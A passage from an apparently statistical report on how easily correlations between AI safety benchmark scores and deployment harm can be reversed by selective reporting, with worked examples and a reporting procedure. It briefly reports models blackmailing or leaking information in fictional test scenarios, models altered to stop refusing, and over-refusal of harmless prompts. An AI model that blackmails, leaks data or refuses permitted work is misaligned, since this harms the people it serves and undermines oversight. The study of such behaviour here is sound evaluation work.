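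How much a developer gains from this depends on how much the variants differ. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing 20. If variants' scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated that the gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, a formula in the original paper gives about 18 points, so the two sides are fairly close on how much luck contributes. They disagree more about the rest of the gain, which comes from real differences between variants. LMArena thinks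 it is good if the site helps developers find their best model.

Singh and colleagues also ran two real tests. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of the researchers worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. In the second, two slightly different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The confidence intervals overlap in both tests, so chance could explain the gaps. But a developer who could publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one would have gained several places.

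Similarity between variants also limits how much a developer can gain from luck. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, testing 27 related variants required the same statistical correction as testing 5 to 19 independent ones.

This is strong evidence that developers test many variants and publish few. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could reverse a proxy–harm correlation this way, because developers select variants only on Arena score, which measures what users like. A result that would do much to reverse the correlation has to be extreme on both proxy score and measured harm, in opposite directions.

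Suppose a developer tests 27 identical copies of a model on a safety benchmark and publishes the best score. If the standard error is 25% of the spread between models, the proxy score improves by about half a standard deviation while the harm stays the same. If the model's harm is 2 standard deviations above average, publishing the best score lowers the numerator of r by about a quarter as much as adding one result at the 2-standard-deviation corner. If the model's harm is average, the numerator barely changes. If every developer in the panel does the same thing, all the proxy scores shift together and the correlation stays about the same.

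If the variants really differ, a developer who selects on the proxy score alone will tend to get a result that follows the trend among them. For example, if variants with safer scores tend to cause less harm, the variant with the best score will on average be less harmful too. The developer would have to measure each variant's harm to know which ones break the pattern.

### Harm data limit every route

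A developer who tests 27 variants and releases one has 27 proxy scores and, at most, one harm rate from production. Measuring the harm rate of an unreleased variant would require giving it to many real users, which is itself a deployment.

The published data reflect this imbalance. Wang and colleagues could test 22 models through ordinary paid access, but they say none of their outcome measures estimates harm in deployment. Williams and colleagues have production rates, but only for four models from one company.

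An outside auditor can make up for the shortage by using simulated harm rates. When Williams and colleagues ran their simulation on WildChat, a public collection of older chats, its estimates missed the production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. For the deception-related categories, the WildChat error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold when the grader couldn't read the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see, though this increase was not statistically significant. Simulation would let an auditor add models much more cheaply. But the simulated harm rate would be another proxy, and a result that departs from the trend might reflect an error in the simulation.

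Someone choosing which results to add has much more freedom when the harm rate is known before the test is written. OpenAI already knows the production rate for fabricated facts, and adding that category would reverse Pearson's r if the failure rate on new prompts were below about 3.2%. Someone who wanted that result could write easy prompts without inventing any numbers. Writing new tests for harms with known rates is probably the easiest way to reverse the correlation in this panel.

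A fixed rule for choosing prompts would make this harder. A test for fabricated facts built from earlier models' failures, as Challenging Prompts was, would be unlikely to consist of easy questions. The actual failure rate is unknown and might be low even on a fair test.

### Which results qualify

A rule that admits only models released for general use would keep artificial systems out of the panel. For example, it would exclude a system that always answers "unsafe", since nobody would release that as an assistant. Such a system would pass the test that Wang and colleagues use, which accepts an R-Judge result if the model gives a usable verdict on at least 90% of the records. Qwen3-32B failed that test because 21% of its output was unreadable. Llama-3.1-8B would qualify under either rule, despite its extreme scores.

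Entry rules can also leave gaps that an evaluator should check. Two models in Wang and colleagues' study had jailbreak test scores but no usable AgentHarm result. Among the 19 models with both scores, the rank correlation between the two safety scores was 0.72 after controlling for performance on knowledge tests. Wang and colleagues then tried 101 possible AgentHarm scores for each of the two models, in all 10,201 combinations, and the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78.

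This worst-case calculation has a much smaller admissible region than a rectangle, because only two results are missing and one coordinate of each is already known. It gives good reason to think that the two missing results would not reverse the correlation, but it doesn't cover models that nobody tried to test.

### What counts as one result

Many evaluation results come in groups, but the reversal count is calculated as if someone could pick each added result separately. In the deployment-simulation panel of 60 results, adding a category brings three results, one for each release, and adding a release brings 20, one for each category.

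Results for the same category often share an error. The forecasts for harassment were too low by a factor of 1.8 for GPT-5.1, 1.9 for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 for GPT-5.4. But the forecast for hate was too low for GPT-5.1, too high for GPT-5.2 and too low again for GPT-5.4.

If a new category fell in the same corner in all three releases, it would add three results at once. Reversing the correlation of 0.91 would then take five new categories at 2 standard deviations, instead of 14 separate results, or three new categories at 3 standard deviations, instead of seven results. The count of 14 therefore overstates how robust the finding is if the main worry is that the study left out some kinds of misbehaviour.

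A new release is less likely to reverse the correlation, even though it adds 20 results at once. If the forecasts and production rates for a fourth release had the same averages and spread as before but a correlation of −1 across the 20 categories, the overall correlation would fall from 0.91 to 0.43. It would take three such releases to make it negative. Even one seems very unlikely, because the same categories tend to be common in every recent GPT model.

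Results for models from the same developer may also be related, since the models often share data and training methods. Wang and colleagues calculated their correlation of 0.72 from 19 models made by only eight developers. When they resampled whole developers instead of single models, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. An auditor who adds results for five variants of one model may therefore be adding only one new source of information.

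### What readers can see

Readers of Chatbot Arena could not see which results developers had left out, because the site removes private comparisons from the data it releases. Singh and colleagues had to collect their own data for this reason. LMArena answers that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that it has always published results only for publicly available models. The blogger Simon Willison replied that this misses the main problem, which is that developers can test dozens of models and publish only the best score. His objection seems right to the extent that readers who know the policy still can't tell how many scores a developer chose from.

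A research team can let others detect selective reporting by registering its categories and scoring rule in advance. Williams and colleagues did this for the 20 categories in their deployment-simulation study, and kept both the categories and the rule when they later updated the forecasts. If they had dropped a category after seeing a bad result, anyone could have noticed by checking the registration.

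They also published three versions of their comparison between the simulation and Challenging Prompts, all using the same nine categories. With the forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release, the p-value was 0.13. It fell to 0.006 after they improved the simulation, then rose to 0.047 after they made corrections to the analysis, one of which fixed an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates. If they had published only the second version, the simulation would have looked considerably better, and readers could not have known that the other two versions gave higher p-values.

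### Choosing from a finite pool

When the candidates are a pool of real results, an evaluator can search the pool instead of assuming a region. The direct method is to add each result alone, then each pair, then each group of three, and so on, calculating the new numerator S′ each time. The reversal count is the size of the first group that makes S′ negative. If no group does, the pool has no reversal count.

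A pool of 27 results has 351 pairs but about 134 million possible selections of any size, which a computer can still check. For a larger pool, a greedy search is a practical start. It repeatedly adds the result that lowers S′ most, recalculating the averages each time. Any reversal it finds is real, but it can miss the best combination, so it may overstate how many results are needed.

A quick test can also rule out a wrong answer. When the selection can be any size, the most damaging one contains every available result that is above the final average on one axis and below it on the other, and no other results. If a proposed selection fails this test, adding or removing a single result would lower the numerator further.

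The data from Williams and colleagues provide a real pool of 27 results that could be added to a panel of nine. The panel is GPT-5.4's results in nine categories, and the candidates are the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in the same categories. Each result consists of a Challenging Prompts score and a production rate.

The pair of added results that lowers the correlation most is violence for GPT-5.1, with an unsafe percentage of 14.5 and a production rate of 11.3 per 100,000, and sexual content for GPT-5.2, with 3.9 and 88.7. These are the closest real equivalents to the two imaginary corner results, but much less extreme. If any number of results can be added, the selection that lowers the correlation most contains 11 of the 27, including all three earlier results for sexual content and all three for violence.

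| Results in the panel | n | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 only | 9 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 and all 27 earlier results | 36 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 and the most damaging pair | 11 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 and the most damaging 11 | 20 | 0.04 |
| The most damaging 11 alone | 11 | −0.60 |

If the nine GPT-5.4 results stay in the panel, no selection from this pool reverses the correlation, although two hypothetical results within the observed ranges can. The pool covers only the same nine categories in closely related models, so it provides little evidence about how adding a new category, such as fabricated facts, would affect the correlation.

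In the last row of the table, the selector can also leave out the GPT-5.4 results, and genuine data are then enough to change the correlation from 0.38 to −0.60. All 11 results come from the same tests and the same company's models, and each would pass a check. The selection can be detected from what it omits. It includes hate results for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, and it has no harassment results. A reader who knew that 36 results existed would ask about the other 25.

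## What happened when real safety evaluations gained more models

The 27 earlier results that could be added to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 panel all come from one company's models and cover the same nine categories. Wang and colleagues provide broader evidence. They found several correlations in small panels of models, then ran the same tests on more models and recalculated the correlations. A few worst-case additions could have reversed the original correlations, and the recalculated ones show the effect of real additions.

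The studies in this section correlate benchmarks with one another, or with a model's behaviour in invented scenarios. Both variables are therefore proxies, and none of the studies measured harm in deployment. Higher scores in these studies mean safer or more capable models, unlike in the OpenAI data.

### From seven models to 18

In an early panel of seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a Spearman correlation of −0.64. Models that correctly identified more harmless records tended to complete more harmful tasks, which Wang and colleagues at first interpreted as a trade-off. By the formula for Spearman's correlation, adding two models whose results most strongly opposed this pattern would have made the correlation positive.

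Adding 11 models changed the sign of the correlation, but the new value, +0.02, is not evidence of a positive relationship. Removing Meta's three models raises the correlation to +0.39, and removing OpenAI's six lowers it to −0.22.

The original correlation was already weak evidence. If two scores are unrelated, a panel of seven models will show a correlation of at least 0.64 in absolute value about 14% of the time, and at least 0.5 about 27% of the time. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets reached 0.5 in absolute value, close to the 27% expected by chance.

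Of the 18 models with published scores, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3 Haiku have the three highest AgentHarm safety scores and three of the four lowest specificities. The correlation among the other 15 is +0.71. Adding these three lowers it to about +0.02, close to −0.01, the lowest value that any three added models could produce.

Picking three models out of 18 after seeing the scores makes them look easier to find than they would be, since there are 816 possible sets of three. But it shows that ordinary published models can come very close to the worst case. It also helps explain why the small panels varied so much. A random set of seven has a 20% chance of missing all three models and a 33% chance of including at least two.

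The three may be unusual for different reasons. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, so it may just be very cautious. The two Llama models refused at most 15%, and their AgentHarm scores may partly reflect weak tool use.

### From 21 models to 40

The second expansion tested whether more capable models behave worse. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two sets of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They measured misalignment safety by putting each model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and recording how often it did neither over 100 decisions. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%.

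Across the original 21 models, capability and misalignment safety had a correlation of −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. Three worst-case additions could have reversed the correlation. Wang and colleagues added models in two stages in July 2026.

The first stage was mainly a check on a different result, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and misalignment safety after controlling for capability. This correlation was +0.41 over 18 models and fell to +0.23 over 25. Wang and colleagues had decided to stop pursuing it if it fell below 0.30, so they left R-Judge out of the second stage. Among the six new models with usable capability and misalignment scores, the correlation between those scores was +0.54, the opposite sign from the original panel.

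After seeing this, they listed 17 more candidate models. They also set rules to exclude runs only for technical problems, such as unreadable or truncated output, regardless of how safe the model looked. Thirteen of the 17 models gave usable results for this comparison.

| Models | n | Correlation of capability with misalignment safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| Added in the first stage | 6 | +0.54 |
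| Added in the second stage | 13 | +0.01 |
| All new models | 19 | +0.07 |
| Everything together | 40 | −0.16 |

(The original figure is −0.45 here instead of −0.44 because Wang and colleagues rescaled the capability scores across the larger panel.)

Before the second stage, they predicted that the correlation for the whole panel would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its 95% interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate of −0.16 was in the predicted range, but the second part of the prediction failed because the interval, −0.54 to +0.22, included −0.44.

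The correlation may not have changed, since the estimated change was +0.27 with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78. The interval for the original correlation, −0.85 to +0.09, also included zero. Wang and colleagues then drew sets of 21 models from the larger panel with the same mix of developers as the original. These sets had a median correlation of −0.17, so a change in the mix of developers doesn't by itself explain the weaker correlation.

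Wang and colleagues call all of their analyses exploratory because they planned each stage after seeing earlier results, and nobody independently recorded when they wrote their plans. The result for all 40 models includes the 21 that prompted the follow-up, so it can't independently confirm findings about those 21. The 13 models from the second stage provide the cleanest evidence because Wang and colleagues fixed the list before collecting those models' scores, but 13 models are too few for a precise estimate.

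If someone had selectively published results for just the six models from the first stage, readers would have seen a fairly strong correlation with the opposite sign from the full panel's. Six models with unrelated scores produce a correlation that large, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

The choice of developers could also reverse the correlation. Within the larger panel, the correlation was +0.59 across eight OpenAI models and +0.71 across five from Anthropic, but −0.60 across four from Google and −0.90 across five from Qwen. An auditor who tested one developer's models and generalised to the others could easily get the direction wrong, although correlations from so few models are very noisy.

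### Why the real additions did less damage

The table compares four of the expansions with their worst cases. The last column gives what the correlation would have been if the same number of added models had all been as damaging to it as possible.

| Scores | First correlation | Reversal count | Models added | New correlation | Worst case for that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (n = 7) | 2 | 11 | +0.02 | +0.91 |
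| Capability and misalignment safety | −0.44 (n = 21) | 3 | 19 | −0.16 | +0.79 |
| MMLU and R-Judge specificity | +0.85 (n = 9) | 3 | 11 | +0.16 | −0.83 |
| Capability and jailbreak safety | +0.08 (n = 21) | 1 | 20 | +0.34 | −0.86 |

The gap arises mainly because the effects of ordinary models partly cancel, while those of worst-case models all add up. If each model's ranks on capability and misalignment safety are measured in standard deviations from the average, the numerator of the correlation is 21 × −0.44, or about −9.2. A worst-case model ranks at the top on both scores or at the bottom on both. Each one adds a little more than 3 to the numerator, so three are enough to reverse the correlation.

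A model whose two scores are unrelated doesn't change the numerator on average, and usually moves it up or down by less than 1. Nineteen such models together would typically move it by about 4, and would have about a 2% chance of moving it to zero. The 19 real models raised it by about 3, roughly as much as a single worst-case model would have.

Adding models whose proxy scores and measured harm are unrelated weakens a correlation. On average, adding 11 such models would have changed the first correlation from −0.64 to about −0.25, and adding 19 would have changed the second from −0.45 to about −0.24. Both correlations actually changed by more than this, so the new models tended somewhat toward a positive correlation. Reversing the second correlation would have required a correlation of about +0.5 among the 19 new models, assuming their averages and spreads were similar to those of the original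 21.

A second reason is that people tend to follow up striking correlations, and a striking correlation in a small panel is often partly due to chance. Adding models then usually brings it closer to its value in the wider population. That value can be zero or have the opposite sign, but it is very unlikely to be near the worst case.

The reversal count is the number of worst-case models that could reverse a correlation, and it doesn't predict what added models are likely to do. In the last row of the table, one worst-case model could have reversed the correlation of +0.08 between capability and jailbreak safety, which made it the most fragile of the four. After 20 additions, the correlation was +0.34, with an interval of +0.03 to +0.60. The interval for the change again included zero (−0.14 to +0.69).

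Checks that use only the existing models can't show whether a correlation will hold in new ones. Across the original 20 models, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks and −0.41 with misalignment safety. Wang and colleagues compared the two correlations in random sets of ten models, and the correlation with misalignment safety was lower in every set. But among the new models they added, that correlation was +0.07. They didn't repeat the task-success test on the new models, so nobody knows whether the contrast holds there.

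### Every possible value for two missing models

In the closest published calculation to a worst-case addition, Wang and colleagues tried every possible AgentHarm score for the two models that lacked one, Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B. The correlation with jailbreak safety, adjusted for capability, was +0.72 without these models and never fell below +0.46 with them.

The correlation was lowest when both models scored 0.90 or more on AgentHarm. That makes sense if both were easy to jailbreak for their level of capability, because their high scores would then put them far off the trend.

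The sign of the correlation looked less certain when Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers. The interval excluded zero for the 19 models with complete scores, but it ran from −0.22 to +0.90 when they set both missing scores to 0.90. They therefore limit the finding to models that can complete AgentHarm's tool-using tasks.

Without the known jailbreak scores, the correlation could have fallen much further. If both scores for each added model could take any value, two additions could lower an ordinary Spearman correlation of 0.72 across 19 models to below 0.3, and four could reverse it. An evaluator with partial data should include the known scores in the calculation, because the result is much more informative than one that lets both scores vary freely.

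Wang and colleagues made a simpler check for InjecAgent, where many models gave some unusable answers. They recalculated the correlations with all unusable answers counted as safe, then with all counted as successful attacks. The adjusted correlation with jailbreak safety barely moved, from +0.20 to +0.18. But this check applies the same rule to every model, while a worst-case calculation would choose separately for each one. That could matter for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score depends heavily on how its unusable answers are counted.

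### Which models are in the panel

Researchers had already noticed that the choice of models matters when comparing general benchmarks, most of which measure capability. People often validate a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models in much the same order as an established one. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks, using results up to January 2024. The Kendall correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the number of models. Across benchmarks, the correlation from a small random panel of models had a standard deviation of up to about 0.25.

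Agreement was also lower among models of similar quality. Two benchmarks may easily separate a very good model from a very bad one but rank the best five differently. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, sampled at random from the full range, and also reporting the agreement among closely ranked models.

Using the recommended ten models reduces random variation but offers little protection against deliberate selection. Even if two benchmarks ranked ten models in the same order, adding four worst-case models would make Kendall's correlation negative.

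Findings that average over many pairs of benchmarks seem much steadier. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. Capability benchmarks in the same group usually ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations within a group were frequently close to zero or negative.

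Desai and colleagues then split the models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and tested nine of their findings in each half. Eight held in both. For the ninth, the estimates had the same sign in both halves, but their intervals no longer excluded zero with half as many models.

One of the nine was a negative correlation between refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones. Adding 26 real, newer models weakened its average across pairs of benchmarks only a little, from −0.51 for the 27 older models to −0.42 for all 53. For a single pair of benchmarks with a correlation of −0.51 over 27 models, four worst-case additions would be enough to make the correlation positive.

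This is good evidence that a broad pattern can last across a generation of models. It is weaker evidence about any one pair of benchmarks, which is what an evaluator with a single proxy relies on, because averaging over pairs hides the ones that changed most.

### Unguarded models can make benchmarks seem to agree

A wide range of models can also overstate agreement where it matters. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* used 13 open models: four ordinary instruction-tuned models, six fine-tuned versions and three "abliterated" models, which had been altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Almost any harm benchmark should distinguish an abliterated model from a carefully trained one.

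The rankings were stable mainly at the two ends. Across different combinations of prompts and scorers, Gemma-2-9B always ranked among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models always ranked among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more, and one model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine of the 13 positions.

The study doesn't report correlations without the abliterated models, so it can't directly show how much they raised agreement. A simple calculation suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose two benchmarks agree only on which two models are the least safe and which one is the safest, and rank the other ten in unrelated orders. Their Spearman correlation would average about 0.54, and removing those three models would reduce the average to zero.

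The reversal count for a correlation of 0.54 over 13 models is three, so readers couldn't tell from it that all of the agreement came from three models. A deletion test would be more likely to show this.

But mixing the two kinds of model didn't guarantee agreement. The average correlation between benchmarks was about 0.85 for adult content and 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Agreement about the extreme models alone would produce a correlation of about 0.54, so in the last three categories the benchmarks must have disagreed about those models too, or ranked the others in roughly opposite orders.

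Whether the wide range is a fault depends on how someone will use the correlation. If a website that hosts open models wants to detect unguarded ones, it should include them in the panel. A company choosing between two well-guarded models needs to know how well the proxy ranks such models, and results from the abliterated models provide almost no information about that.

A panel with too little variety causes the opposite problem. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined 81 models' results on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines several safety benchmarks. On three of its four datasets about refusing harmful requests, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. Stewart and colleagues note that the same datasets may still work well for weaker models, so adding such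 models could make an unchanged benchmark look informative again.

The fourth dataset, HarmBench, still distinguished between the models, but its items didn't all measure the same thing. A statistical model with separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text predicted the answers better than one with a single score. Whether a model reproduces copyrighted text probably depends more on what it memorised in training than on whether it recognises a harmful request. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on the single overall score, the two groups still performed differently on 13 items. When they matched on the three separate scores, only one such item remained. They caution that matching on three scores could also hide real differences between the developers.

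If a benchmark's items measure several things, its correlation with another score will partly depend on which developers' models are in the panel. For example, adding several models that refuse dangerous requests but readily reproduce copyrighted text could lower HarmBench's correlation with a test of dangerous requests, even if both tests worked as intended.

### Changing the score instead of the models

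Several of these studies found opposite signs without adding any models. Wang and colleagues correlated R-Judge scores with misalignment safety over the same 18 models, controlling for capability. The correlation was +0.41 when R-Judge was scored by specificity and −0.46 when it was scored by recall, which counts only the unsafe records. Both scores come from the same answers. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but an evaluator could have reported either as "the R-Judge correlation".

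*SSP-Bench* (2026) contains a similar example. It generates new safety prompts and compares the results with those of existing fixed-prompt leaderboards. Across ten models, the average HELM Safety score had a Kendall correlation of +0.60 with safety on the generated prompts. XSTest, one of its component benchmarks, had a correlation of −0.51 because it penalises models for refusing harmless requests. Reversing either correlation by adding models would take three worst-case additions, but replacing the average with XSTest reverses the sign with the original ten.

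The two approaches also gave very different results for some well-known models. Five of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3, scored at least 93% on a fixed leaderboard called aiXamine but refused fewer than 70% of the generated harmful prompts. All five ranked in the top twelve on the leaderboard and the bottom five on the new test. An evaluator who happened to leave out these five models would have found much better agreement.

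Some disagreement is expected because the tests measure different behaviour. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found that 24 of 40 benchmarks for AI agents record only unsafe behaviour and don't measure whether the agent can still do harmless work. On these benchmarks, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A very cautious model can therefore rank near the top on one safety test and near the bottom on another, as Claude 3 Haiku did on AgentHarm and R-Judge specificity, and both scores can be accurate.

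## How to report a proxy–harm correlation

Every published correlation depends on choices such as which results to collect, which to leave out, how to score the rest and which coefficient to use. Evaluators can report these choices clearly enough for readers to try the alternatives.

### A reporting procedure

1. Fix the inclusion rule before collecting any results. The rule should state which models, categories or configurations qualify, and what happens to unusable runs. Without one, somebody could pick 11 genuine results from OpenAI's 36 and report a correlation of −0.60 when the full set gives 0.38.

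2. Publish every pair of values and a scatter plot. With the pairs, readers can compute any coefficient on any scale. The plot shows at a glance whether one distant result creates the whole correlation, which the reversal count can miss. In the deployment-simulation study, the tables of Williams and colleagues give 38 of the 60 pairs as numbers. The other 22 are in bar charts, so checking the correlation of 0.91 means reading values off a chart.

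3. Give Pearson's correlation and at least one rank correlation. For the nine GPT-5.4 categories they are 0.40 and 0.78, and a reader who sees only one of them gets the wrong impression. If the evaluator took logarithms, the report should explain how they handled zeros.

4. State the reversal count together with its admissible region, in the original units. "Two added results" means little until readers know that those results may have failure rates of up to 21% and production rates of up to 110.2 per 100,000.

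5. Count linked results as one. OpenAI's four releases and nine categories make a panel of 36 results. Within the observed ranges, reversing its Pearson correlation takes five added results but only two added categories, because each new category brings four results. GPT-5.4's nine results alone also take two categories, so the three earlier releases add no protection against a missing category.

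6. List the eligible results that somebody ran but left out, with the reason for each. Readers can't work this out from the published data, however complete the rest of the report is.

Results for models from the same developer can also be related. Across 20 models from nine developers, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.71 between MMLU, the academic knowledge test, and R-Judge balanced accuracy. Removing any one developer's models left the correlation between +0.66 and +0.82. Adding four worst-case models would reverse it, by the formula for Spearman's correlation. The study included six OpenAI models, so one new developer could easily supply all four.

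### The nine GPT-5.4 categories as an example

A report on the nine-category table could read as follows:

> Across the nine categories that have both values for GPT-5.4, the unsafe percentage on Challenging Prompts and the production rate per 100,000 responses have a Pearson correlation of 0.40 (95% interval −0.36 to 0.84), a Spearman correlation of 0.78 and a Kendall correlation of 0.58. Eleven other tracked categories have no Challenging Prompts score. If added categories stay within the observed ranges (0.0–21.0% and 3.7–110.2 per 100,000), two could make the Pearson correlation negative, and three could make either rank correlation negative. If they can take any possible values, one is enough for Pearson, two for Spearman and three for Kendall. Including the 27 results in the accompanying table for the same categories in GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gives a Pearson correlation of 0.38.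 Over the three successive releases, Challenging Prompts correctly predicted whether a category's rate would rise or fall in 16 of 27 cases. The correlation is some evidence about which misbehaviours are common in GPT-5.4, but not evidence that a model with better scores is safer.

A one-sentence summary should keep both coefficients, the number of categories, the number of added results that can reverse the correlation (two), and the region where they must fall.

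### A decision rule for omitted results

The reversal count is most useful when readers can compare it with the number of eligible results that the evaluator left out. If the evaluator left out at least that many, the published data alone don't establish the correlation's sign. If the evaluator left out fewer, adding them could not reverse the sign, whatever their values within the admissible region.

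The rule works for the 11 results picked from OpenAI's 36. Their correlation is −0.60, and adding three results within the observed ranges of those 11 would make it positive. The selector left out 25 results, so the rule gives a warning, and adding those 25 changes the correlation to 0.38.

The rule also gives many false alarms. For GPT-5.4's nine results, the count is two and 27 earlier results exist, so the rule gives a warning, but including the earlier results barely changes the correlation. If Wang and colleagues had run all their models at the start and held some back, the rule would have given a warning for each of their four expansions, but only one correlation changed sign, from −0.64 to +0.02. In total, there are six warnings and two changes of sign.

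This seems acceptable because the evaluator can easily clear a warning. The evaluator already has the omitted results and can publish them or, if the individual values are confidential, report the correlation with them included. A warning doesn't mean that the correlation's sign is probably wrong.

A false assurance would be worse, and it can happen if omitted results lie outside the admissible region. Six of the 27 earlier OpenAI results lie outside GPT-5.4's observed ranges. For example, GPT-5.1's failure rate on harassment was 29.4%, above GPT-5.4's observed maximum of 21.0%. The rule should use all possible values unless the evaluator can confirm that every omitted result is inside the region.

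Pearson's correlation often has a count of one under that condition, so even one omitted result warrants a warning. Rank correlations are more useful here. For a panel of 60 results with a Kendall correlation of 0.7 and no ties, the count is 19, so 18 omitted results could not reverse the sign, whatever their values.

Private variants usually have proxy scores but no harm rates. A report should list them separately so that readers can keep their proxy scores fixed and vary only their harm rates.

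### How many results an auditor should choose

An auditor who adds fewer results than the reversal count can't change the sign of the correlation in the combined panel. The count is therefore the smallest number of independently chosen results that could test the sign. For the correlation of 0.91 in the deployment-simulation study, an auditor would need 14 results at 2 standard deviations on both axes, or five new categories with three results each.

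An auditor who adds only the smallest number of results that could reverse the correlation will almost never see a reversal, because real results usually shift the correlation much less than worst-case results would. It is better to analyse the auditor's results separately as well as combined with the original ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 7 independent results if the true correlation is 0.9, 29 if it is 0.5, and 47 if it is 0.4.

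An auditor can also spot-check a developer's list of omitted results. Suppose the list has M entries and the reversal count is k. For the omitted results to reverse the sign, at least k of them must be off-trend, meaning above average on one axis and below it on the other. (The averages here are for the published panel plus those off-trend results.) If exactly k are off-trend, a random sample of m entries misses all of them with probability

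$$\binom{M-k}{m}\Big/\binom{M}{m}$$

With 27 omitted results and a count of two, the auditor must check 21 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one off-trend result. If the count were 14, checking four would be enough. An off-trend result is a good reason to ask for the rest of the list, though it doesn't prove that the sign is wrong. When the count is very low, the auditor may as well ask for the whole list at the start.

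The auditor has to draw the sample. If the developer chooses which omitted results to show, the calculation no longer applies.

### OpenAI's preregistration

The study by Williams and colleagues shows both the value and the limits of preregistration. They filed their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research plans, on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20. They report that nobody on the team looked at the production outcomes until April 21.

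The amendment changed the forecasts but kept the 20 categories, the hypotheses, the scoring rule, the statistical tests and the measurement window, which ran from 7 to 21 days after release. That window had closed more than three weeks before the amendment. Registry records can show when the team filed its forecasts but not what it had seen by then, so the claim that the team was blind to the outcomes rests on its own account.

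Their primary hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast misbehaviour rates better than reusing the previous model's rates. The p-value was 0.64 with the March forecasts and 0.20 with the April ones. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected an error they had made in copying GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts. The correction raised the p-value to 0.66, and the previous model's rates now scored slightly better on average. They reported the hypothesis as unsupported.

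The fixed list of categories strongly affected the result. The score measures how surprising the observed number of incidents would be if the forecast were right, and the test averages the difference in scores over the 20 categories. For fabricated facts, the forecast was 127.2 per 100,000, the old rate was 267.7 and the outcome was 322.3. Without that category, the average would have favoured the simulation, though far from significantly.

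The second hypothesis was that the simulation would also beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts. The final result supported this hypothesis, but Williams and colleagues say it should not be called confirmatory because they made corrections after seeing the outcomes.

They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of responses, and their audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found none. This is useful evidence about missing categories, although it depends on the audit catching any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

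None of the three hypotheses is about a correlation, so the correlation of 0.91 is a descriptive finding. To register a correlation properly, an evaluator would also have to specify the coefficient, the scale, the treatment of zeros and the admissible region.

### Direction of change and size of error

A correlation across categories is a poor guide to how a new model will differ from the current one, and that difference matters most for a release decision.

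Williams and colleagues used Challenging Prompts scores to forecast GPT-5.4's production rate in each category. They fitted a line relating the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of the production rate for the three earlier models, then applied it to GPT-5.4's score. The nine forecasts have a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the actual rates, but some were far too low. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 11.4, about 16 times the forecast. For extremism, the actual rate was more than 30 times the forecast.

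The error for non-violent wrongdoing occurred because GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt in that category, while GPT-5.2 had failed 7.7%. The fitted line therefore predicted that the behaviour would almost disappear, but its production rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4. These errors hardly affect Pearson's correlation because both categories are rare, and the correlation depends mostly on harassment and sexual content.

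A table listing each category's forecast, actual rate and the ratio between them would make such errors obvious. It would also show whether the forecasts were too low, which is usually the more dangerous mistake.

Directional accuracy, the share of cases in which the evaluator correctly predicts a rise or fall, has another advantage. It has its own reversal count, which doesn't depend on an admissible region because every wrong prediction counts the same. The table gives the number of further wrong predictions that would bring each method below 50%:

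| Method and cases | Correct | Further errors to fall below half |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all changes | 20 of 27 | 14 |
| Challenging Prompts, all changes | 16 of 27 | 6 |
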